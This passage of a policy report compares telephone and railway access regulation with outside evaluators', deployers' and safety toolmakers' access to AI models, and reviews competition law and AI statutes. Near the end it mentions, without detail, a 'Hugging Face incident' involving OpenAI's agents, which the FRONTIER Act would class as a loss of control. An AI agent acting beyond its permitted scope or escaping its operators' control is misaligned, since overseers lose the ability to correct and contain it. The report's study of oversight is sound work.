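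The Act allowed lawsuits only after the state regulator's final order. Courts dismissed 13 of GTE's 17 early lawsuits, and GTE withdrew another. Mini found that these lawsuits did not measurably lengthen the talks, but suspects that they led AT&T to expect an expensive fight. Despite its tougher demands, GTE didn't get better prices than the Bell company in the same state. Those demands may have led to better prices for both, perhaps because regulators didn't want to treat two large companies very differently.

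Competitors also entered the Bell companies' areas more than those of other local companies. In California, for example, they resold 1.9% of the Bell company's business lines and 0.7% of GTE's by the end of 1998. Differences in the size and density of the areas explain some of this gap. After accounting for them, Mini still found more resale of business lines in Bell areas, but no difference for residential lines.

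AT&T funded the study and supplied some of the data, but most of the rest came from legal documents, so other people could check the dates and lawsuits. A more serious objection is that the Bell companies' areas were more attractive, so AT&T may have pushed harder to enter them. Mini answers that a Bell company with a more profitable area to protect should have resisted more, and that the Bell companies were also faster in California and Texas, where Bell and GTE areas were fairly similar. GTE may simply have been more aggressive, but Mini found little sign of this before 1996.

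The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that a duty to share works better when the company also gains something by obeying. The Bell companies lost this incentive once they had permission to sell long-distance service, and the US Department of Justice warned that granting permission too early would make them less cooperative. In New York, the Bell company that became Verizon left many competitors' orders unfilled in late 1999, around the time it won this permission. The unfilled orders led to the Supreme Court's Trinko judgment.

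### Investment and quality

Cheap access can also discourage companies from building networks. Suppose an upgrade costs $100 million and has an even chance of earning $220 million or nothing. On average it earns $110 million, so it is worth building. If a regulator lets competitors rent the upgraded network so cheaply that a successful upgrade earns only $120 million, the average falls to $60 million and the owner won't build it. Competitors won't build one either if renting is cheaper.

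In *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, Grajek and Röller (2012) studied more than 70 telephone companies in 20 European countries over ten years and found that access rules reduced investment by both the former monopolies and their competitors. They also found that regulators tended to require more access where the former monopoly had invested more, which would make a company wary of investing. According to innovations-report's *Access regulation discourages investment by new entrants*, the researchers estimated competitors' lost investment at €18.1 billion. Grajek and Röller disclosed that Deutsche Telekom had initiated and supported the work. As Germany's former monopoly, it stood to gain from weaker access rules.

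Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven reached a more favourable result in *Unbundling the Incumbent* (2015), which compared local areas across the UK as competitors began renting lines from BT, the former British monopoly, and installing their own broadband equipment in its exchanges. Their arrival increased the number of households with broadband only in the early years, but it continued to improve quality, largely because they offered faster connections than BT. Competition from cable companies, which had their own networks, increased both take-up and quality.

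The two studies measured different things, so both can be right. If a competitor spends £100 per customer on equipment in BT's exchange instead of £500 on its own line, investment falls by £400 per customer, but the customer may still get a faster connection. The British study also covered only Britain, where unbundling had worked fairly well, while Grajek and Röller averaged over many countries whose regulators enforced access with varying success. Neither result shows whether the public gained overall, because cheaper and faster service now may mean fewer new networks later.

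### Separating the network from the rest of BT

British regulators tried to change how BT treated competitors by changing its internal organisation. BT owned nearly all of the country's local telephone lines and sold telephone and broadband service to the public. Competitors had complained for years about slow and unreliable access to its lines. In 2005 BT made legally binding promises, called undertakings, to the communications regulator, Ofcom, to avoid a wider competition inquiry that could have led to a break-up.

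BT put its local network into a new division, Openreach, which opened in January 2006 with its own managers and offices. BT tied the managers' bonuses to Openreach's performance instead of BT's overall performance, and restricted its retail staff's access to competitors' information. A board with a majority of independent members monitored whether BT kept its promises.

The most important promise was equivalence of inputs. For the main network products, Openreach had to supply BT's own retail business and its competitors with the same product, at the same price, on the same timetable, through the same ordering systems. Under a weaker rule, BT could have kept a fast system for itself and built a separate one for competitors, leaving regulators to judge whether the two were comparable. With a shared system, a fault in the ordering software delayed BT's own customers too, so BT had a reason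 to fix it.

After this, the number of unbundled lines, which competitors rented and connected to their own equipment, rose from roughly 200,000 at the end of 2005 to more than five million three years later. Separation was not the only cause, because BT had also cut the rental price sharply in 2004 and 2005 under pressure from Ofcom.

The equal-treatment rule didn't guarantee good service. Openreach could take three weeks to install a line and still comply, as long as every provider waited that long. Ofcom added minimum standards for repairs and installations in 2014. In 2017 it fined BT £42 million because Openreach had misused its contract terms to reduce the compensation it owed other providers for late business lines. BT expected to repay those providers about £300 million.

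The undertakings also left BT in charge of Openreach's budget and strategy. Ofcom concluded in 2016 that BT still had the ability and incentive to make investment decisions that favoured its own retail business. In March 2017, BT agreed to turn Openreach into a legally separate company with a mostly independent board and a duty to treat all its customers equally. BT still owns Openreach and the network, and sets Openreach's overall budget.

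Fibre lines running all the way to the building reached about 2% of British homes and small businesses when Ofcom reported in 2016, and about 69% of homes by mid-2024. Legal separation may have helped, but Ofcom also gave competitors better access to BT's underground ducts and poles during this period, and many of them built their own fibre networks. Openreach then had to build faster to keep its customers. No one can tell from one country's figures how much each of these changes contributed.

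### What carries over to AI

AT&T's safety argument was partly true, but the FCC protected the network without letting AT&T decide who could connect. A similar approach could work for some access to AI models. An outside body could certify that an evaluator vets its staff and stores confidential material securely. A developer would then have less reason to approve each person individually, as OpenAI does with Transluce's employees. The scheme should also cover the developer's own staff and tools, as Part 68 covered the telephone companies' equipment. Otherwise the developer could press for strict rules that applied only to outsiders.

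Technical standards would be harder to write for AI than for telephones. The electrical limits of a telephone line changed slowly, so a manufacturer could meet them once and sell the same device for years. AI developers replace their models every few months. A standard for connecting a safety filter might outlast several models, because the format for sending and receiving text changes less often than the models. But a certificate that an evaluator can safely fine-tune one model might offer little assurance about the next, which could have more dangerous abilities.

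The possible harm is also much greater. If a faulty answering machine disturbed the network, the telephone company could disconnect it. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a thief has copied them, and a person who has learned from a model how to make a weapon can't unlearn it. An AI regulator that waited for proof of harm, as the FCC eventually did, might wait too long. But letting a trusted evaluator send ordinary prompts to a model already on sale adds very little risk, so a developer should need much stronger evidence to refuse that than to refuse a copy of the weights.

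AI developers also have to worry that outsiders will use their access to copy a model, which AT&T did not, because nobody could copy a telephone network by using it. Developers therefore have a better case than AT&T had for some limits on what outsiders do with access, especially when the outsider sells models.

The telephone cases also suggest that a right of access will achieve little unless someone measures the service outsiders get. The 76% late-delivery rate in New England became public through a lawsuit, years after Litton had left the market. A regulator could have required AT&T to publish the rate every month.

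Unequal treatment is easier to measure when outsiders make many similar requests, which is also why a fairness audit needs enough queries. If a network owner completes 90% of its own orders on time and 80% of its competitors', 1,000 orders in each group would be enough to establish the gap, but 20 would not.

Companies that build on AI models send millions of requests, so a regulator could test for equivalence of inputs by comparing response times and launch dates, as described earlier. An evaluator might ask a developer for something only a few times a year, and each request may be different, so statistics would rarely reveal unfair treatment. A regulator would need a record of each request, the developer's answer and the reasons for it, similar to the list of refusals that Transluce plans to publish. Equivalence of inputs is also harder to define for evaluators, who may need things that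 no product team uses.

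## What opening the railways showed about access and safety

Railways give better evidence than telephones on whether opening a bottleneck to competitors makes it less safe, because telephone regulators rarely had to worry that a new competitor would cause deaths. On a shared railway, one company's driver can pass a red signal and hit another company's train, and a cracked rail endangers whichever train crosses it next.

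### American rules for sharing track

Most American freight railways own their track as well as the trains on it. *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Surface Transportation Board* (Scudder, 2025), a federal appeals court judgment, contrasts them with trucking companies, which can all use the public highways. A railway can generally refuse to let another railway use its track, and some factories can reach only one railway.

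In the early 1900s, railways in Pennsylvania's coalfields owned mines and also carried coal for independent mines, which complained of high rates and a shortage of wagons. An early remedy was the commodities clause of 1906, a form of structural separation that barred railways from carrying goods they had produced or owned, except timber and supplies for their own use. Three years later the Supreme Court weakened the clause by ruling that a railway could still carry coal from a company whose shares it held. Congress dropped the clause in 1995. A similar rule for AI would achieve little if it covered only outright ownership, because Amazon and Google are linked to Anthropic through shares and contracts.

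In St Louis, one association controlled both railway bridges over the Mississippi, the main ferry and the terminals on each bank. Fourteen of the 24 railways that reached the city owned the association, and no other railway could use its facilities unless every owner agreed. The US government asked the courts to break up the association.

In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), the Supreme Court found the arrangement illegal but kept the shared system, because one system served the city better than several would. It ordered the owners to admit any other railway as a co-owner on fair and equal terms. Railways that didn't want a share could pay to use the facilities, on terms as close as possible to the owners'. Later courts built the essential-facilities doctrine on this decision.

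Shared ownership still needs supervision. The large freight railways jointly own the Belt Railway of Chicago, which moves wagons between their networks. Progressive Railroading's *STB tightens oversight of Belt Railway of Chicago* (2026) reports that the Surface Transportation Board, the federal railway regulator, is supervising it more closely.

Trackage rights let one railway run its own trains and crews over another's line. The visiting train obeys the owner's signals and dispatchers, and its driver must be qualified on the route, so the owner keeps control of traffic. Railways can still have long disputes over the price. In 2026 the US Surface Transportation Board set what the railway BNSF must pay to use a stretch of track near Lake Charles, Louisiana, according to Progressive Railroading's *STB sets compensation terms for BNSF's use of Rosebluff Lead* (2026). The case was before the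 courts in November.

### Forty years without an order

Under reciprocal switching, a customer's local railway moves the customer's wagons a short distance to a competing railway, which carries them the rest of the way. Suppose a chemical plant can reach only one railway, which charges $5,000 a wagon for a long journey. With switching, that railway might charge $400 to move the wagon to a nearby junction, and a second railway might charge $3,900 to carry it from there. The plant would then pay $4,300 a wagon, whether it used both railways or the first railway matched their combined price.

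In 1980, Congress expressly let the regulator order such agreements while removing other access rules that had gone too far. Regulators had kept almost every possible route between two places open at the same price, whatever each route cost to run. By the 1970s the railways were in financial crisis, partly because of these uneconomic routes, and earned too little to pay for necessary improvements. Cheap access can therefore threaten safety by leaving the owner without money to maintain the track.

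In 1985 the regulator adopted rules that a shippers' group and the railways' trade association had negotiated. A customer who wanted switching had to show that the railway had abused its market power, not just that it had a monopoly. The Surface Transportation Board acknowledges in *Eliminating Regulatory Barriers to Competition* (2026) that the regulator has never ordered switching under these rules. The shippers' group counts four requests, all unsuccessful, and none in the last 30 years.

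In 2024, after widespread delays during the pandemic, the Board tried a test based on service. It measured whether wagons arrived on time, whether journey times were consistent, and whether the railway made local deliveries and collections on schedule. If a large railway fell short on any of these without an accepted excuse, such as a natural disaster, and switching was practicable, a customer served by no other large railway could get it for three to five years. Large railways also had to report their performance every week.

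Railway companies challenged the rule, and the court struck it down in July 2025. Judge Scudder held that the Board had to find a railway's service inadequate before it could order switching in the public interest. The Board had stated that its three measures did not define adequate service. The rule would also have let the Board order switching after a railway had fixed the problem. As far as the court knew, the Board had not yet used the rule.

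In January 2026 the Board proposed to repeal the 1985 rules and judge each request individually. The coal, chemical, cement and petroleum industries supported the proposal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Oil and Chemical Sectors Back Repeal of Railroad Access Limits* (2026). *Railroads and shippers weigh in on STB's plan to boost rail competition* (2026) reports that railways asked for limits on future cases but did not explicitly reject switching. On November 6 the Board was still reviewing the proposal and expected to take its next step that month, according to the Surface Transportation Board's *Case Status*. It expected to return to the 2024 rule in March 2027.

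Repeal could help customers because the 1980 law also allows switching where it is "necessary to provide competitive rail service", a ground the 2024 rule didn't use. The Board's defeat suggests that an AI law that measured how quickly developers answered evaluators' requests would also have to define a breach, such as answering fewer than 90% of them within ten working days.

### Splitting up British Rail

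State-owned British Rail ran both the track and the trains until the government divided it into about 100 organisations and privatised them from April 1994 (Evans, *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, 2007). Railtrack took over the track and signals. Train companies ran passenger services, mostly with trains they leased from other firms. Railtrack hired contractors to maintain the track and often hired different ones to replace it.

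Work that British Rail had coordinated internally now depended on contracts between separate companies. To prevent a collision, for example, Railtrack had to put signals where drivers could see them, and train companies had to train drivers to obey them. On October 5, 1999, a driver passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London, and 31 people died in the collision. Drivers had passed that signal at red eight times in the previous six years. The train company could retrain its drivers but had to rely on Railtrack to move the signal.

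Railtrack also judged whether train companies were safe enough to use its track. Each company wrote a safety case, a document explaining how it would control its risks, and under the original rules Railtrack decided whether to accept it. Railtrack had a commercial interest in these decisions because the companies paid it access charges. The Health and Safety Executive, a government body, reviewed Railtrack's own safety case. At the end of 2000, the government gave the Executive the job of reviewing the train companies' safety cases as well.

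### The broken rail at Hatfield

On October 17, 2000, a train from London to Leeds derailed at about 115 miles an hour on a curve south of Hatfield. Four people died and 70 were injured. The official final report found that the outer rail had broken and then fragmented because of "multiple and preexisting fatigue cracks" (quoted in North Mymms History Project, 2023). Such cracks form when wheels repeatedly press on the same part of a rail.

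The industry already knew about the damage. Railtrack owned the rail, Balfour Beatty inspected and maintained it, and another contractor, Jarvis, was responsible for replacing it. They had planned to replace the rail but hadn't done so, and nobody had ordered trains to slow down in the meantime. The investigators concluded that Balfour Beatty had managed inspection and maintenance badly, and that Railtrack had not managed Balfour Beatty's work effectively. *Remembering Hatfield*, by the industry's safety body, RSSB, blames a collective failure to act on warnings.

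Any of the three companies could have assumed that another had the danger under control. A speed limit would have protected passengers until the rail was replaced, but it would have delayed trains, and Railtrack had to compensate the train companies for delays. After the crash, Railtrack imposed more than a thousand speed restrictions because it didn't know how many other rails had similar cracks. A year later, it went into administration, a form of insolvency.

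In 2005 Balfour Beatty pleaded guilty to a safety offence, and a jury convicted Network Rail, which had taken over from Railtrack. The Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002) advised the industry on maintenance and inspection, but the legal proceedings delayed the final report until July 2006.

In May 2002 a train derailed at Potters Bar on a set of points, the movable rails that guide trains from one track to another, which contractors had maintained. An industry inquiry could not prove a single cause but identified flawed maintenance as a likely one, according to Public Finance's *Inquiry finds flawed maintenance most likely cause of Potters Bar train crash* (2005). By 2004 Network Rail had moved routine maintenance from contractors to its own staff, but this didn't prevent similar failures.

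Another train derailed on faulty points in February 2007, at Grayrigg in north-west England, and one passenger died. This time Network Rail's own staff had missed an inspection. Investigators also found that the company didn't fully understand how to design, inspect and maintain the bars that hold the movable rails in place, according to SHP Online's *Design flaw and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment*. Network Rail had taken maintenance over from its contractors, but it still needed someone to make sure that the inspection happened.

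### What happened to accident rates

Evans, a professor of risk management, tested whether privatisation had made the railway more dangerous. The data covered almost all fatal railway accidents from 1967 to 2003, along with the most important non-fatal train accidents. British Rail had already been getting safer, so comparing accidents before and after 1994 would have made privatisation look good even if it had slowed the improvement. Evans therefore compared the accidents after privatisation with British Rail's earlier trend.

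Suppose British Rail had eight accidents for every 100 million kilometres its trains travelled, and the rate was falling by 5% a year. If that trend continued, the rate would be about 4.8 after ten years. A privatised railway with a rate of six at that point would be safer than British Rail had been, but it would fail the test because six is above the trend.

Evans found that every class of accident was less frequent than the yardstick predicted. Only deaths in collisions and derailments were higher than expected, because of the Ladbroke Grove crash. It killed nearly eight times as many people as the Hatfield crash, but each counts as one accident. Evans concluded there was no evidence that privatisation had made safety worse.

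The railway writer Christian Wolmar disagrees and cites Hatfield as evidence that the sell-off contributed to crashes, according to the BBC. Both views can be right, because confusion between contractors can cause a particular crash even while better trains and signals make the railway safer overall.

One crash is also weak evidence of the accident rate. In *Fatal train accidents on Britain's main line railways*, which used data up to 1999, Evans estimated an average of about 1.2 fatal train accidents a year. If such accidents happen independently, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 70%. Halving the average would still leave a 45% chance. A fatal crash soon after privatisation was therefore likely even if the railway had become much safer.

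The same uncertainty limits Evans's favourable result. At 1.2 fatal accidents a year, the average over a decade would be 12, but a total from about 9 to 15 would be unremarkable. A 20% increase in the underlying danger would therefore be very hard to detect from fatal accidents alone. The non-fatal accidents in Evans's data help because there are more of them. Broken rails can give an even earlier warning, and they had become more common in the late 1990s while the overall accident record still looked good.

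New safety equipment also makes it hard to isolate the effect of privatisation. Using data up to 1999, Evans projected 26 fatal accidents between 2000 and 2024 without a new system that automatically stops trains at red signals, and about 14 with the system, which the government had made compulsory. In a 2020 update, Evans put the average at 0.17 fatal accidents a year, about a seventh of the 1999 figure, after 12 calendar years without a fatal collision, derailment or overrun.

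That run ended in August 2020, when a train derailed at Carmont in Scotland, killing three people. The train had hit stones washed onto the track from a drain. A contractor had not built the drain to the design, and Network Rail hadn't noticed.

### Britain's return towards integration

Network Rail has remained separate from most train companies, but the government has been bringing them back together. It began taking the remaining privately run passenger franchises into public ownership in 2025. In November that year it introduced a bill to combine most of them with Network Rail in a new state company, Great British Railways. Its main reasons were unreliable services, high costs and unclear responsibility for both.

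Freight companies and independent passenger operators would still need to use the new company's track. The company, Great British Railways, would decide on their requests while running its own passenger trains, and the Office of Rail and Road, the railway regulator, would hear appeals. The regulator would also keep its safety role, so Great British Railways wouldn't judge the safety of its competitors, whereas Railtrack once judged the safety of its customers.

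### How European law divides the work

European Union law has gradually opened national railways to competing operators, but it doesn't require track and train companies to be fully separate. Germany's Deutsche Bahn, for example, owns both. The law instead requires safeguards against discrimination. It also gives safety duties to four kinds of organisation.

| Organisation | Safety role | Must be independent of |
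|---|---|---|
| Train company | Holds a safety certificate and controls the risks from its trains and staff | – |
| Track manager | Holds a safety authorisation and controls the risks from its track and signals | – |
| Safety authority | Checks and supervises both | Train companies and track managers |
| Accident investigator | Finds the causes of serious accidents and recommends changes | Train companies, track managers and the safety authority |

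A train company that operates in several countries can get a single certificate from the EU's railway agency. Train companies and track managers must control risks from their contractors, so neither can pass on all of its responsibility through a maintenance contract.

Britain adopted this division while it was in the EU and has largely kept it. Its Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) investigated a 2006 freight derailment under the EU's safety directive, as its report *Derailment of a freight train at Cricklewood Curve* (2007) records. RAIB can publish without the track owner's consent or a court verdict. It finished its Grayrigg report in 2008, four years before a court fined Network Rail.

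The investigators can't order anyone to make changes. RAIB's *Annual Report 2006* lists 133 recommendations from that year's reports and explains that the safety authority must make sure the companies concerned consider them, then tell RAIB what the companies did. An embedded AI evaluator usually has no regulator following up its recommendations. If METR recommends a change at Anthropic, for example, Anthropic decides how to respond.

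A review from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, found no evidence that restructuring had harmed safety in Australia, Canada, the United States, Japan, Britain or the EU as a whole. But it drew on only a few studies, and only some of the evidence concerns separating track from trains, because "restructuring" covers very different reforms. Canada and the United States mostly kept track and trains in the same companies, and Japan divided its national railway into regional companies that mostly run passenger trains on their own track.

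### Responsibility for a shared AI model

The railway evidence doesn't show that outsiders generally make a shared system unsafe, but the Hatfield derailment does show that access rules need to specify who must act when someone finds a fault. Suppose a hospital notices that its AI assistant sometimes recommends dangerous doses. The assistant's maker reports this to the model's developer, which plans to fix it in the next version. Unless someone has a duty to restrict the assistant in the meantime, patients could remain at risk.

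A rule could require the assistant's maker to withdraw the dosing feature within one day and the developer to warn other customers within three days. The deadlines would depend on the danger, but the rule would assign each duty to a named company before anything went wrong.

Railtrack's early role is another reason for an independent body to certify outsiders, with the developer only supplying technical information about the risks. OpenAI's right to approve each Transluce employee is similar to a power that Britain took away from Railtrack.

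The comparison works best for deployers, who run their own services on a shared model much as train companies run trains on shared track. It is weaker for evaluators who need a model's weights, because anyone with the weights can copy the model, while a train company can't copy the track by using it. Railway inspectors also had long experience of cracked rails and missed signals, whereas an AI evaluator may be looking for a kind of failure that nobody has seen before.

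Evans could use decades of accident records to distinguish one bad year from a worsening trend. AI has no comparable record, and developers replace their models so often that one model's accident rate may be a poor guide to the next model's. Railway crashes usually affect one train or a few, so engineers can learn from a crash before a similar one happens elsewhere, whereas a fault in a widely used model can reach thousands of companies on the same day.

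## What the law already requires

If an AI developer denies an outsider access, the outsider can try using competition law, which occasionally forces a powerful firm to deal with others. Newer AI laws also subject developers to some inspection. But as of December 2026, no American or EU law gave independent evaluators a general right to test a model against its developer's wishes.

### The American test for essential facilities

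In the 1970s MCI sold long-distance calls in competition with AT&T, and it needed AT&T's local lines to reach its customers. AT&T refused some of the connections. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), a federal appeals court held that this was illegal and listed what a company must show to get access to an "essential facility":

- A monopolist controls the facility.
- A competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it.
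- The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
- The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

The Supreme Court made such claims much harder to win in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A law firm that bought telephone service from one of Verizon's competitors argued that Verizon had broken antitrust law by serving those competitors badly and leaving their orders in New York unfilled. The Court rejected the argument, saying that it had never recognised the essential-facilities doctrine and that the doctrine served no purpose where a regulator could already order access. It also worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and leave judges to set prices and terms.

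The Court allowed for some exceptions, such as *Aspen Skiing* (1985). In that case, the larger of two ski companies ended a joint ticket that had presumably been profitable, then refused to sell its competitor lift tickets even at full price. Its willingness to give up sales suggested that it wanted to damage the competitor.

No American regulator can order a developer to share its model, so the Court's point about regulators doesn't apply to AI, though its other objections do.

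### From Bronner to Android Auto

European law began with a similarly strict test. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that refusing access would be illegal only if the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the small publisher, had no objective justification, and concerned a service the small publisher could not do without. The small publisher could still sell papers by post and in shops. It would also have had to show that a second delivery network would be uneconomic even for a newspaper with as many readers as the larger publisher's.

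The *Android Auto* case relaxed this test for platforms that a dominant firm has opened to others. Android Auto shows smartphone apps on a car's screen. In 2018 the energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking’s refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025).

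The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) established that a dominant platform's refusal to give an outside app access can be illegal when access would make the app more attractive. Luther's *ECJ facilitates enforcement of claims of app providers against dominant platforms* (2025) points out that this departs from *Bronner*, because access no longer has to be essential to the app's survival. Ashurst's *Does the Essential Facilities Doctrine stand after the Android Auto ruling?* adds that a competition authority must still show that the refusal could harm competition.

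Google had argued that it had no template for charging apps. A template is the standard software design that lets a type of app run on Android Auto. The Court held that the lack of a template justifies a refusal only if making one is technically impossible or would compromise the platform's security or integrity. Otherwise, as Pinsent Masons explain, the dominant firm must build the template within a reasonable time and may charge an appropriate fee for it.

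Existing regulation also has nearly opposite effects on antitrust claims in the EU and the US. In a 2021 case about Slovak Telekom, the Court of Justice held that *Bronner*'s strict conditions don't apply where the law already obliges a network owner to give access. Under *Trinko*, a similar obligation would weaken the antitrust claim of an American company seeking access.

Both routes are slow compared with the life of an AI model. MCI sued in 1974 and was still in court nine years later. Enel's dispute took more than six years. Temporary orders, like the one in the WhatsApp dispute, are faster but rare.

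### Three outsiders under the same tests

The table gives a rough estimate of how strong a claim each outsider would have. All of them would first have to show that the developer is dominant.

| Outsider | US law after *Trinko* | *Bronner* | *Android Auto* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Weak, unless the developer ends profitable dealings | Weak while other models will do | Plausible |
| Safety toolmaker | Weak | Weak | Plausible |
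| Evaluator | Very weak | Very weak | Weak |

A deployer has the most natural claim, because it often competes with the developer's own application and loses sales if the developer cuts it off. Windsurf's dispute with Anthropic looks a little like *Aspen Skiing*, since Anthropic stopped supplying an existing customer that was willing to pay. But Windsurf could offer Gemini instead, and Anthropic could defend the cutoff by citing its shortage of computing power. Anthropic also had only 40% of business spending on model access. European courts presume dominance at roughly 50%, and American courts usually look for a much higher share.

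Suppose a toolmaker wants the raw reasoning text that a developer's own monitor uses. In the United States, *Aspen Skiing* wouldn't help it if the developer had never supplied the text. In Europe, the toolmaker could argue that the developer has opened its model to outside software and that the text would make the toolmaker's monitor more attractive. The developer would reply that competitors could use the text to copy its model. It seems to be an open question whether such copying counts as a threat to the platform's security or integrity, or only to the developer's profits.

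An evaluator has the best argument that access has no substitute, because nobody can audit Claude by testing Gemini. But the legal tests depend on harm to competition. An evaluator that sells nothing is not a competitor under the *MCI* test, and under *Bronner* there is no competition from it to eliminate. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) asks whether the newer test requires the two companies to compete, or whether it is enough that access makes the app more attractive to consumers. Even if they don't have to compete, a free report on a model's dangers is hard to treat as an app. A commercial testing firm would have a stronger case, especially against OpenAI, which owns a competing product, Promptfoo.

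The type of access probably matters too. Developers have opened their APIs to outsiders, so *Android Auto* might apply to an ordinary API account. They have kept weights and activations for their own use, so a court could well apply the stricter *Bronner* test to that access, which is also the hardest for an evaluator to get.

### Inspectors, auditors and uninvited outsiders

AI laws don't depend on harm to competition, so they suit independent evaluators better than competition law does, but most of them give access to someone else. A regulator's right to inspect a model helps an evaluator such as METR only if the regulator hires it. A duty to hire an auditor creates work for evaluators, but the developer normally chooses the auditor. An evaluator the developer doesn't want would need its own legal right of access.

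The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the last row of the table, is still a bill.

| Law or code | Who gets access | Who chooses them | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission and its experts | The Commission | In force since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | External evaluators | The developer | Voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Nobody | – | In force |
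| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody | – | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | An annual auditor | The developer | Audits start in January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | An annual auditor and, at the largest developers, a licensed verifier | The developer | Not yet law |

### What European law gives each outsider

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's written answers don't settle whether it is obeying the law. It can also investigate models that may pose risks across the EU, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. It can demand access through an API or other technical means and ask for source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

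This is far more access than METR had in the Hugging Face inquiry, where investigators could not query the main model involved, as Goyal and colleagues note. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, so METR or Apollo could in principle enter a company on its behalf. The Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92 so far.

Under the Act, developers must also supply companies that build on their models with documentation of what the models can and can't do. Those companies can file a complaint with the Commission if a developer breaks the rules, but the Act doesn't guarantee them continued supply or a fair price.

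The Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter commits them to having qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. It suggests a public call lasting 20 working days as a reasonable search for evaluators. After release, developers should give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including its reasoning text and a version with few safeguards. Developers promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules on testing and disclosure.

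That promise resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. But developers write the criteria for judging evaluators' applications, and a rejected evaluator can't enforce the code. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the Digital Services Act, a related European law, researchers can apply to a national regulator for data to study the risks of a very large social network or search engine. If the regulator approves them, the company must provide the data. The company can ask the regulator to change the request to protect security or trade secrets, but it doesn't choose the researchers. This right covers platforms' data and doesn't extend to AI models in general.

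### Cloud and AI under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act regulates "gatekeepers", companies that the Commission has designated because many businesses depend on them to reach customers. Its list of services includes operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not AI models as such. The Commission can still regulate a model that forms part of a listed service. It can also help rival AI products that depend on a listed service, as it did in its July 2026 order on Android.

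The Act's usual thresholds include 45 million monthly users in the EU, which suits consumer apps much better than cloud services. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds anyway, and aimed to finish in about a year. A designated cloud company could not use its business customers' private data to compete with them, but evaluators would still have no right to test anything. The data restriction would help deployers and Anthropic, which has warned investors about how much its cloud suppliers can see.

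### State laws in America

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. A developer that used none can simply report that. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report what its agents had done in the Hugging Face incident. Goyal and colleagues explain that the reporting duty applies to a "critical safety incident", which the law defines narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside a test.

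Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the law otherwise very similar to California's and New York's. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with its obligations, which is different from testing whether the model is dangerous. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

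### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. It went to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

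The bill's heaviest duties would fall on developers that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It counts a developer together with its affiliates, so integration can move a lab into a higher tier. A lab that earned $200 million and spent $3 billion on AI over three years would be in the middle tier on its own, but could be in the top tier if a large technology group owned it. Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic probably wouldn't have that effect, because the definition of an affiliate depends on control. Read literally, the definition also covers only control "through an intermediary", so it might leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, though this looks like a drafting mistake.

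Middle-tier developers would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own safety plans. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, so Meta couldn't use Scale AI, which it partly owns. The auditor would get the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, but the developer could ban note-taking and require the auditor to work on site.

Top-tier developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their precautions were good enough. The organisation would also cover models the developer used only internally. It would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and describe any important limit on its access. In the current agreements, OpenAI decides what is confidential. Under the bill, however, federal officials and participating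 state attorneys general could challenge a redaction, and the department would decide within 30 days.

A verifier that couldn't get records could refer the matter to the federal attorney general and those of participating states. The penalty could reach $1 million a day, or $365 million for a year-long refusal. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

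The bill would take away developers' power to decide who is qualified, much as Britain took away Railtrack's power to approve train companies' safety. But a developer could still choose among licensed verifiers and avoid one known for being strict. Deployers and makers of safety tools would get no access rights.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. In return, developers would face a broader federal reporting duty. The bill counts any loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident.

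### Promises and the government's own testers

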